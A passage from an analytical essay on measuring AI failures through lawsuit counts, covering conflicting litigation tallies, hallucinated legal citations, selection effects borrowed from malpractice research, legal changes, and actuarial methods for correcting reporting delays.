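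Finally, a second person codes a random sample without seeing the first person's answers. Suppose two coders each read 100 complaints and decide whether they allege an AI failure. The first says yes to 30 and the second to 35, and they agree on 85 of the 100. Some of that agreement is luck. If they had answered at random, but at the same rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 56 percent. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

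κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually regard 0.66 as decent. The 15 disagreements are more useful than the score because they show which rules are vague. The coders can then rewrite those rules and recode the cases.

### Why the counts disagree

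The 327 percent figure comes from a count of 168 federal district court cases, published on the legal site JD Supra in April 2026 and summarised in AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026*. The 137 percent figure appears in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re report that Hill and Pocock wrote in association with MIT and Testudo. Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025* traces it to Testudo, which sells insurance against AI lawsuits. The 35 percent figure is from J.S. Held.

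| | Federal count | Gallagher Re and Testudo | J.S. Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI cases in US federal district courts | Generative AI suits in the US | AI suits of all kinds, 93 percent of them in the US |
| New suits in 2024 | 22 | About 150 (estimated below) | 62 |
| New suits in 2025 | 94 | About 350 (estimated below) | 84 |
| Growth in 2025 | 327% | 137% | 35% |
| New suits in 2026 | 26 in the first months | Not yet published | 73 by the end of June |
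| Total | 168 since 2022 | More than 700 from 2020 to 2025 | 426 |

The estimates for Gallagher Re and Testudo follow from their growth rates. Suits grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, including 59 percent in 2024 and 137 percent in 2025. If there were x suits in 2021, there were 10.78x in 2025, 10.78x ÷ 2.37 = 4.55x in 2024, and 4.55x ÷ 1.59 = 2.86x in 2023. If the number for 2022 was between those for 2021 and 2023, and the number for 2020 was no higher than that for 2021, the six years add up to between 20.2x and 23.1x. A total of 700 suits then gives an x between 30 and 35, and roughly 350 suits in 2025.

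By Testudo's figures, there were more than 30 generative AI suits in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The federal count has only 7 AI cases of any kind in 2022. Testudo is probably using a much wider definition, and it may also be searching state courts. It benefits commercially if companies worry about lawsuits, which doesn't make its count wrong but is a good reason to ask for the list of cases.

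J.S. Held's slower growth may partly reflect the kinds of AI it covers. Its monitor includes older ones, such as facial recognition and software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. People were suing over those well before chatbots, so a surge in chatbot suits would raise its total by a smaller percentage. But the difference in scope does not explain why J.S. Held found only 84 suits in all courts in 2025, when the federal count lists 94 in federal courts alone. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 federal cases, so the federal count may list related suits separately, and J.S. Held may merge some of them.

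J.S. Held has the most recent figures of the three, with 31 new suits in the first quarter of 2026 and 42 in the second. Its *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) projects that filings will more than double in 2026. At the pace of the first half, the year would end with 146 suits, about 74 percent more than in 2025. Filings would more than double if they grew by about 9 percent in each of the two remaining quarters. If they kept growing by 35 percent a quarter, the total would be just over 200.

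Academic totals vary too. The George Washington database tracks about 260 cases, according to GW Law's *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* cites a count by researchers at the same university of more than 150 US suits arising from AI incidents in five years. Both figures could be right, since the database also includes cases in which no AI system failed.

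### Keeping only the failures

Many AI lawsuits have little to do with whether AI works. An author can sue over a chatbot trained on their book even if the chatbot never makes a mistake. Patent suits are about who owns an invention, and securities suits are about what a company told its investors. An indicator of AI failures should leave all of these out, or at least count them separately.

Published breakdowns make it hard for outsiders to tell which AI lawsuits involve AI failures. Gallagher Re and Testudo attribute 11.9 percent of their suits to patents and 11.2 percent to copyright. Another 10.2 percent are personal injury claims, but the report ties these to privacy violations and the misuse of personal data. The remaining two-thirds could be almost any kind of claim.

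About 69 percent of the 353 suits in J.S. Held's database at the end of 2025 did not concern intellectual property. In July 2026 the firm said that copyright and content-creator claims made up the majority of AI litigation. That can't be true of the whole database, because even if all 73 new suits were about intellectual property, the share would be only about 43 percent. The firm presumably meant new filings, in which case at most 36 of the 73 were about something else, a smaller share than among the earlier suits.

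The growth in those other suits depends on their 2025 total, which the firm has not published. The table compares the first half of 2026 with an average half-year in 2025 under two assumptions about that total.

| | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suits | 42 | 73 | 74% |
| Other suits, if 31 percent of 2025 filings were about intellectual property | 29 | At most 36 | At most 24% |
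| Other suits, if half of 2025 filings were about intellectual property | 21 | At most 36 | At most 71% |

Removing intellectual property suits eliminates more than two-thirds of the growth if 2025 had the same mix of suits as earlier years, but hardly changes the trend if copyright cases already made up most of the suits by then. Some of the other suits are not about AI failures either, such as a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to Colorado's AI law and class actions over the use of people's voices to train AI.

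The failure suits have become more serious. White & Case finds that most product liability cases against generative AI companies are over deaths. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, the plaintiff alleges that the Gemini chatbot instructed a user to kill himself. Plaintiffs have also begun to sue over harm that chatbot users did to other people, and over sexual deepfakes. The deepfake suits are borderline because the system gave users what they asked for. They belong in a count of failures if the complaint alleges that the developer left out a reasonable safeguard, as these complaints generally do.

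Shareholder suits over AI are also rising quickly. Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School counted 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Related Lawsuits Drive Sharp Rise In Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). Of those 15, seven concerned AI development, five data centres and four infrastructure or hardware, with some overlap. None concerned self-driving cars. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) counted 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 by September 2025. The firm says some of the complaints concern the technology itself, but many allege that AI was not bringing in the revenue or demand that the company had claimed.

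Cornerstone and Stanford track the fall in a company's market value from its peak during the period covered by a suit to the day after that period ends. For the 15 AI suits, these falls totaled $1,349 billion, of which two suits accounted for $1,235 billion. An index that used these sums to measure the severity of AI harm would mostly reflect two companies' share prices.

### Court filings with invented citations

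AI tools sometimes make up court decisions, and people who use them to write legal documents sometimes cite those decisions to a judge. These cases should be counted separately. The underlying lawsuit is usually about something else, such as an unpaid debt, so a count of AI lawsuits would miss it. The court also sees the false citation directly in the filing, so the failure enters the public record quickly and nobody has to prove an injury.

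The best-known list is *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. The list had 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 by 29 December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). On 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, twenty times the total eighteen months earlier (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

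The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

Late additions could explain much of the decline, though. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026. The database had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so it has since gained about 230 older ones, an increase of a third. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives consistent figures from October, with 1,264 cases from 2026 and 939 from earlier years, for a total of 2,203. The third quarter would need only 16 percent more cases to match the current total for the second. The second quarter will gain some too, but it has already had three more months of late additions.

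Some evidence also goes against Charlotin's explanation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o were much more accurate than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 then did worse, inventing 6.57 percent of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document. However, GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and many people were using later models by autumn 2026, so the experiment does not rule out a real improvement this year.

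The count also depends on how hard judges and opposing lawyers look. In a bankruptcy appeal in the Seventh Circuit, a dissenting judge complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and thought sanctions would be appropriate. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Without the dissent, the public record might not have mentioned AI. Charlotin's own searching also affects the count. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material, but a citation checker that Charlotin built found at least two examples.

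If courts begin to check citations automatically, the number of recorded cases could jump even if people file no more false citations than before, but the technology is not quite ready. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. When GPT-5 could search for sources, it caught 84.4 percent of the errors (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of its warnings that were correct), was 55.0 percent, which implies a precision of about 41 percent. A clerk would therefore have to check every warning, and roughly three in five would be false alarms.

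Some of the growth in invented citations may also come from people who would not have gone to court before. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases and found that the share with a self-represented party had risen from a long-term average of 11 percent to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, which generative AI can easily produce.

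An analyst can reduce this problem by counting only entries that involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 such entries in the US in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. This series is better for comparing years, although it still depends on detection. Neither series is much help in identifying which AI systems are failing. For 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

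British counts also vary with the search method. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases across the UK in October 2026. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism read published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales affected by AI misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's count includes misuses of AI besides fake citations and other hallucinations, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge "weep". Lee's count covers more years and more courts, and includes suspected cases.

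### A coding sheet for three cases

The rules above give the following rows for three real disputes.

| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | *Gavalas v. Google* | *xAI v. Colorado* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | US federal court, Northern California | US federal court, Colorado |
| First complaint | 2023 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Harm | Money lost after wrong advice about fares | A user's death by suicide | None from an AI system |
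| System | Customer-service chatbot | Gemini chatbot | None in particular |
| Defendant's role | Deployer | Developer | Government; the AI developer is the plaintiff |
| Date of harm | 11 November 2022 | October 2025 | None |
| AI's involvement | Found by the tribunal | Alleged | Not applicable |
| Failure suit? | Yes, but outside a count of US courts | Yes | No |

All three would qualify as AI cases under a broad definition, but a count of failures in US courts would include only *Gavalas*. Coders could still disagree about the date of harm in *Moffatt*, because Moffatt lost money only when the airline refused the refund, some time after the chatbot's wrong answer. The date of the wrong answer is probably better for an indicator of AI failures, because that is when the system failed, and the date does not depend on how quickly the airline handled the refund request.

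## Which harms become lawsuits

The number of lawsuits over AI could double without any increase in harm if the people harmed became twice as likely to sue. A trend in lawsuits therefore reflects both changes in the amount of harm and changes in selection, the process that determines which harms become lawsuits.

A victim first has to notice the harm and trace it to an AI system. The law has to recognise the claim, and a lawyer usually has to take it on. The dispute must then reach a court, instead of going to arbitration or ending in a private settlement. Each step has a pass rate, which is the share of people who get through it among those who got through the earlier steps. Multiplying the number of harms by all five rates gives the number of lawsuits:

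Lawsuits = harms × noticed × traced to AI × recognised by law × taken by a lawyer × brought to court

In the invented example below, every dispute that finds a lawyer reaches a court, so the last rate is 1.

| Step | Pass rate, first year | People left | Pass rate, second year | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Victim notices it | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
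| Victim traces it to AI | 0.4 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 3,000 |
| Law recognises the claim | 0.2 | 400 | 0.2 | 600 |
| Lawyer takes the case | 0.25 | 100 | 0.4 | 240 |

If victims became 1.5 times as likely to trace a harm to AI and 1.6 times as likely to find a lawyer, 100 lawsuits in the first year would become 240 in the second (1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4), even with no change in the amount of harm. That 140 percent increase is slightly larger than the 2025 rise in the Gallagher Re and Testudo count. If companies then added arbitration clauses that kept 60 percent of these disputes out of court, the third year would have only 96 lawsuits. Someone who saw only the count would think AI had become much more dangerous and then safe again.

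### Where people drop out

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents from two incident databases and found that most harmed people who had not used the system, such as a person whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake. She may never see the video, and if she does, she may not be able to find out who made it or with which tool. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind such images, it was built on an open-source model, which may leave no obvious company to sue. Job applicants know they were rejected but often don't know that software was involved.

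Other harms are obvious to the victim but give no right to sue. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026), a study of 559 US federal court opinions involving AI, describes several obstacles. A negligence claim typically needs an injury that has already happened, so near misses rarely reach court. Constitutional discrimination claims need proof of intent, which is hard to find in an opaque algorithm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided whether the algorithm had caused any harm.

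The next obstacle is how lawyers are paid. American injury lawyers typically take about a third of whatever the client recovers, and nothing if the client loses. A third of Jake Moffatt's $812.02 from Air Canada would have been about $270, too little to interest most lawyers, while a third of the removals customer's $40,000 settlement is about $13,000. Class actions, which let many people with similar claims sue together, can make small losses worth a lawyer's time. Yu and colleagues counted 37 opinions that involved a class action. People can also sue without a lawyer. Chatbots may be making that easier, since the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party has risen well above its long-term average.

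Arbitration and private settlements keep some of the remaining disputes out of court records. Many companies' terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. If the removals customer had accepted such terms and sued anyway, the company could have asked the judge to send her to arbitration, but her complaint would already be in the court's records. A customer who goes straight to arbitration leaves no court record. A customer who lost $800 will probably do nothing, because she cannot join a class action. People who never used the system have usually not accepted its terms, so arbitration clauses may cause harms to outsiders to be overrepresented in the public record.

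California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about their consumer cases, including the business involved and the outcome, so analysts can find some of the disputes that court records miss. Settlements are harder to find, especially those reached before a lawsuit is filed. Settlements reached after filing leave the complaint public but can keep the evidence secret, as happened with Firestone.

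### What hospital records show about claims

To find the overall pass rate, researchers need a count of harms that does not depend on anyone complaining. No such count exists for AI as a whole, but medical researchers have compiled several from hospital records.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study randomly sampled 30,121 patient records from 1984 at 51 hospitals in New York State. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* reported that treatment had injured patients in 3.7 percent of hospital stays and that negligence had caused 27.6 percent of those injuries. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues, 1991) then matched patients to malpractice claims from across the state. Eight of the 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. Weighting the sample to represent the whole state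 gave an estimated claim rate of 1.53 percent among these patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 3.2 percent.

The researchers estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries per claim. Someone with only those statewide totals might conclude that 13 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim, which is more than eight times the matched rate. That figure is too high because most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers had not judged negligent. People could easily make the same mistake with AI by dividing the number of lawsuits by an estimate of the number of harms.

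*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the exercise with 14,700 records from 1992. Of the patients injured by negligence, 97 percent did not claim. The researchers matched 18 claims to patients in the sample and found negligence in 4 of them and no injury from treatment in 10. Still, negligence had injured 22 percent of the patients who claimed, compared with about 1 percent of all patients, so a claim was a real but weak sign that something had gone wrong. Both percentages rest on small numbers, especially the 22 percent.

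The study compared 109 negligently injured patients in Colorado who had not claimed with 256 people who had. The odds of being at least 75 years old were seven times as high among the patients who had not claimed, and the odds of having only a minor disability were about six times as high. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were also less likely to claim. *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim*, a study of families with injured children, found no effect of family income but, like the Colorado study, found that serious injuries were much more likely to lead to claims. It also found that negligence made a claim much more likely.

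An AI system that mostly harms poor or elderly people could therefore produce few lawsuits relative to the damage it does. Software that wrongly flags people for benefit fraud is a likely example, although people did sue over MiDAS, an automated system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims.

Comparing places is as risky as comparing years. The table combines the New York and Utah–Colorado results with those of an earlier California study.

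| | Utah, 1992 | Colorado, 1992 | New York, 1984 | California, mid-1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injuries per 100 hospital stays | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Claims per 100 doctors per year | 7.1 | 7.3 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Negligent injuries per claim | 5.1 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 10.0 |

California's hospitals had the lowest rate of negligent injury of the four states, although California had the most claims per doctor, which would suggest that its medicine was the most dangerous. Californians also made the fewest claims per negligent injury. The last two rows conflict, perhaps because doctors in different states treated different numbers of hospital patients or because the studies collected claims differently. The California and New York data also come from periods when malpractice claims were surging.

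### Claims without an error

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) started instead from 1,452 closed claims at five insurers. Doctors read each claim and decided whether a medical error had caused the injury. They found no error in 37 percent of the claims and no injury in 3 percent. These claims were much better founded than those in New York or in Utah and Colorado, most of which showed no negligence. The later study is probably the better guide to the quality of claims, because its reviewers read many more of them and had the insurers' complete files as well as medical records. However, they also knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced them, and second reviewers agreed only moderately with the first on whether an error had occurred (a kappa of 0.63).

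Insurers or defendants paid 73 percent of the claims that involved an error and 28 percent of those in which the patient was injured without one. Of the paid claims in these two groups, 82 percent involved an error. Successful claims without an error also brought smaller payments, and they accounted for only 12 percent of all compensation. An analyst who counts paid claims, or adds up the money, will therefore get a cleaner measure of failures than one who counts every claim, but will miss 236 of the 889 claims that involved an error, because they went unpaid.

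Trials were a much worse filter. Of the claims with an error, 10 percent went to a verdict, compared with 23 percent of those without one. Claims without an error accounted for 117 of the 208 verdicts, or 56 percent. Someone who studied only the verdicts would conclude that most malpractice claims were unfounded, even though most claims in the full set of files involved an error.

### Why tried cases are unusual

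*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) offers a general explanation for why cases that go to trial differ from those that don't. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee) sets out Priest and Klein's model and reviews four decades of attempts to test it.

The model places each case on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff and the defendant each estimate where the case lies, with some error, and work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if:

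P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount of damages.

Suppose that $300,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $30,000 more than settling. The right-hand side is then $60,000 / $300,000, or 20 percentage points. In a close case, the plaintiff might judge that the conduct falls exactly on the legal standard, and so expect a 50 percent chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence, the defendant will put the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent. The plaintiff will not accept less than $120,000 and the defendant will not pay more than about $78,000, so they go to trial.

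Now suppose the defendant's conduct was much worse. The plaintiff places it three standard deviations beyond the standard and the defendant places it two beyond. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates of the plaintiff's chances of winning are now 99.9 and 97.7 percent. The plaintiff would accept as little as about $270,000 and the defendant would pay up to about $323,000, so they settle.

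Close cases tend to go to trial, while many of the clearest failures end in settlements. Court judgments about AI may therefore omit the incidents with the strongest evidence against the system.

Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials if both sides had the same amount at stake and could predict outcomes very accurately. This became the most famous part of the article, but nearly all later studies found a different win rate. Priest and Klein had assumed that about 99 percent of cases settled, whereas Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, because judges dismiss or decide many cases without a trial.

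The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, has survived, but the direction of the bias varies. In the malpractice files, weak claims were more likely to reach a verdict. Klerman found the reverse in thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions. For a while, judges asked juries for verdicts even in settled cases, and juries found 37 percent of those defendants guilty, compared with 82 percent in cases without a settlement. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), by Klerman, Lee and Eric Helland, found hardly any difference between settlements and judgments in New York, although the data also fit models that include selection.

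An analyst therefore cannot correct a count of AI judgments with a standard factor borrowed from another field. Win rates may still tell an analyst something about the underlying cases. Klerman and Lee show that such inferences are possible under many plausible assumptions, although Priest and Klein thought they were not.

Published opinions are even more selective, because many disputes end without one. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), which compares published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, suggests that the share of disputes without a published opinion is particularly large in that field. This matters for AI because hiring software is a common target of discrimination suits.

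### Court opinions and the AI Incident Database

Yu and colleagues compared AI disputes in federal court with incidents in the AI Incident Database. They searched a government archive of court opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", last searching on 25 April 2026. This produced 727 opinions that mentioned AI in the first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team wrote the coding rules, and GPT-5 applied them to most of the remaining 559. People checked a random 50, and agreement on the topic labels had a kappa of 0.86.

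In 217 of the opinions, AI was only a tool in the legal process, as when someone filed a document containing AI-generated text. The other 342 concern AI more directly.

| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 39% | – |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% | 13% |
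| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 7% | 11% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4% | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% | 5% |

To compare opinions with incidents, the paper calculates percentages from a total of 469 opinions, although its topic counts add up to 559. The share for discrimination depends heavily on which total is used. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance account for 147 incidents, or 14.9 percent of roughly 988. Discrimination cases make up 3.9 percent of the 559 opinions, 6.4 percent of the 342, and 10.6 percent of the 207 that remain without intellectual property, which the incident categories barely cover. The 3.9 percent figure suggests that courts see very little of the problem, but the gap between 10.6 and 14.9 percent could be chance because there are so few opinions.

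Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their search terms could have missed opinions that used words such as "algorithm" or "automated decision system". Those words seem particularly likely in disputes over hiring and lending, so the search may have missed some discrimination cases. This weakens the evidence that AI discrimination rarely reaches court.

The largest mismatch concerns failures of the AI systems themselves. The category for safety problems, failures and limitations contains 261 incidents, or 26 percent, and no category of court opinions matches it. This is partly because the incident categories describe what went wrong, while the court categories describe the legal grounds for the dispute. A chatbot that misleads a customer is a system failure in the incident categories, but might be a consumer protection case in the court categories. The missing category therefore does not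 mean that a quarter of incidents never produce a lawsuit. Someone could find out how many do by looking for a lawsuit over each of the 261 incidents.

The harmful conduct category is also an imperfect proxy for AI failure. Its 38 opinions include a negligence case against the railway company Norfolk Southern over its use of automated track monitoring, which an analyst would probably want to count, but also a company's complaint that others had used its AI service without paying.

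Large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence account for another 84 incidents, or 8.5 percent, and also have no matching court category. This gap is more likely to be real, because the harm is spread across so many people that few have an individual injury to sue over.

Yu and colleagues conclude that outcomes in federal court depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing law recognises. Their count of opinions cannot fully establish this, since it does not cover disputes that settled or went to state courts. But evidence from harms that the law makes unusually easy to sue over supports their conclusion.

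### When lawsuits exaggerate harm

Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent for face and fingerprint scans, sets statutory damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Plaintiffs can seek these fixed amounts without proving a loss. In 2019 the state's supreme court confirmed that people could sue over a violation without showing any further injury. Of the 25 opinions about biometric technology in Yu and colleagues' collection, 23 were mainly about privacy.

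The sums involved are also poor measures of severity. In 2023 the same court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out by face scan on 250 days could have claimed for 500 violations, or up to $500,000 at the lower rate. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company, which reduces the figure to $1,000 for the same scans.

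Lawyers can also distort a record by adding to it. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts reports of suspected side effects from anyone. From 2003 to 2011, lawyers submitted most of the reports that linked isotretinoin, an acne drug, to inflammatory bowel disease, while many patients were suing over it. Lawyers submit only a small percentage of reports about drugs in general. Later studies of patients mostly found no increase in risk, despite the alarming number of reports. A public AI incident register would face the same problem, so it should record who submitted each report and whether that person has a stake in a lawsuit.

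Lawyers have the most reason to recruit clients when they expect a company to settle with everyone at once. *The Verdict Valuation Paradox* (2023), from the consulting firm Brattle, warns that claims filed in anticipation of such a settlement may differ greatly from earlier ones. News coverage can have a similar effect, as it did with the Firestone complaints. A report about a chatbot and a suicide may lead other families to look through a relative's messages for the first time, which raises the share of harms that people trace to AI. Their claims may be entirely valid, but the sudden rise would not mean that chatbots had become more dangerous. The date of each harm helps distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in reporting. If most of the new lawsuits concern events from before the coverage, the harm began before the rise in lawsuits.

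### When the law changes

A new law can abruptly change the share of harms that become lawsuits. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

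If these rules raised the share of recognised claims in the invented example from 0.2 to 0.3, the first year's 100 lawsuits would become 150 with no extra harm. The increase will probably be gradual, because older products stay under the old rules. Analysts should record when each system went on the market and report lawsuits under the old and new rules separately.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. If European lawsuits over bad financial advice from chatbots rise as fast as lawsuits over injuries, the new rules are unlikely to be the main cause of the increase.

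In the United States, a change in the law could easily reduce the number of lawsuits. Section 230 already blocks some suits over recommendation algorithms. It covers content from others, so a company whose chatbot writes the harmful text has a weaker case for protection, but a court ruling or new statute could widen the immunity. Congress could also override state law (preemption), which would affect many AI cases because most American injury suits rest on state law.

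The United States still has no general federal AI law. A White House order of December 2025 sought to curb state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot by itself abolish a victim's right to sue under state law. If Congress abolished that right, plaintiffs would probably rush to file before the deadline, and new lawsuits would then fall sharply. An analyst should mark the date of any such change on the chart and avoid drawing a single trend line through it.

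### Estimating the trend despite selection

One remedy is to track a fixed set of harm types separately. The best candidates are serious harms with an obvious link to AI, such as deaths in self-driving car crashes or wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match. Victims or their families usually notice these harms, and lawyers are more likely to take the cases. Even then, most victims may not claim. In Utah and Colorado, the chance of a claim was only 3.8 percent when negligence had caused a significant or major disability. But a low claim rate does not distort a trend if the rate stays steady, which is more likely within one type of harm than across all AI harms.

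Surveys can measure some of the rates directly. *Studying Disputes*, which draws on an American research project on civil litigation, recommended combining samples of court cases with surveys of the public and of organisations. Researchers could ask people about losses of a kind that AI can cause, such as losses from acting on wrong advice on a company's website. They could then ask whether people knew what had produced the advice, whether they complained and whether they saw a lawyer.

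If 2 percent of 10,000 adults reported such a loss, the survey could estimate the share of these 200 people who blamed an AI system to within about seven percentage points. But if they sued as rarely as New York's patients filed claims, only three of them would have sued, too few to learn much about lawsuits. The survey would also miss every harm that people hadn't noticed. To find those, independent reviewers would have to read random samples of companies' chat logs, much as the Harvard reviewers read hospital records.

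Where a rate remains unknown, the analyst can use a range. The calculation needs only the change in each rate, not its level:

Growth in harm = growth in lawsuits ÷ growth in the share of harms that become lawsuits

In the invented example, lawsuits grew by a factor of 2.4. Suppose the analyst believes that tracing became 1 to 1.5 times as likely, access to a lawyer became 1 to 1.6 times as likely, and the other rates stayed the same. The share of harms that become lawsuits then grew by a factor of 1 to 2.4, so harm could have stayed level or grown by any factor up to 2.4. If a survey showed that tracing had become at least 1.4 times as likely, the upper limit on harm growth would fall to about 1.7, but the analyst still could not tell whether harm had risen.

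A larger rise in lawsuits would be more informative. If lawsuits had grown fivefold, harm would have grown by a factor of 2.1 to 5 under the original ranges. The analyst could then conclude that harm had at least doubled, without knowing how many people AI had harmed in either year.

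## Correcting for the delay between harm and lawsuit

Even if the share of harms that become lawsuits never changed, the reporting lag would make the latest year's count too low. Actuaries have standard ways of estimating how many claims are still to come, and an analyst can apply them to lawsuits if the records include the date of each harm. But the estimates can go badly wrong if lawyers start to file faster, which may well happen with AI.

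### Four delays

The time between a harm and a published result has four parts: harm to discovery, discovery to filing, filing to outcome, and outcome to publication. The removals customer discovered the chatbot's mistake within weeks, because the lorry crashed, and sued about nine months later. A job applicant rejected by hiring software may not find out for years that software was involved. How long a suit lasts depends mostly on the court's workload and whether the two sides settle. Courts usually publish a judgment quickly, but the terms of a confidential settlement may never become public.

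Only the first two delays affect a count of new lawsuits, while all three affect a count of verdicts. The third is often the longest. American malpractice claims, for example, take about five years on average from injury to resolution.

Limitation periods, the legal deadlines for suing, cap some of the delay. In the United States, the period for personal injuries is often two or three years. In many states it starts only when the victim discovers the harm, or reasonably should have, and for children it often doesn't run until they turn 18. A count of suits over car crashes may therefore be nearly complete after three or four years, while someone harmed at the age of eight might still sue a decade later. Legislatures can also change the deadlines. Friedland's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a standard actuarial textbook, lists shorter limitation periods among the changes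 that can alter how quickly claims close. A shorter deadline would probably also make people sue sooner, which would look like a rise in harm.

Including recent harms can also make the delay between harm and lawsuit look shorter than it is. Every suit filed by the end of 2025 over a harm from that year was filed within a year of the harm, and the slower suits are not in the record yet. The plaintiff in *Gavalas v. Google* sued about five months after the death, but if another family takes two years to sue over a death from the same month, their suit will not appear until late 2027.

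### The chain-ladder method

The chain-ladder method uses older years to estimate how much a recent year's count will grow. The analyst sorts lawsuits by the year of the harm and records the running total at the end of each year. In this invented example, the count begins with harms from 2023, and plaintiffs file every suit by the end of the second year after the harm.

| Year of harm | Suits by the end of that year | One year later | Two years later |
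|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 2024 | 20 | 60 | ? |
| 2025 | 40 | ? | ? |

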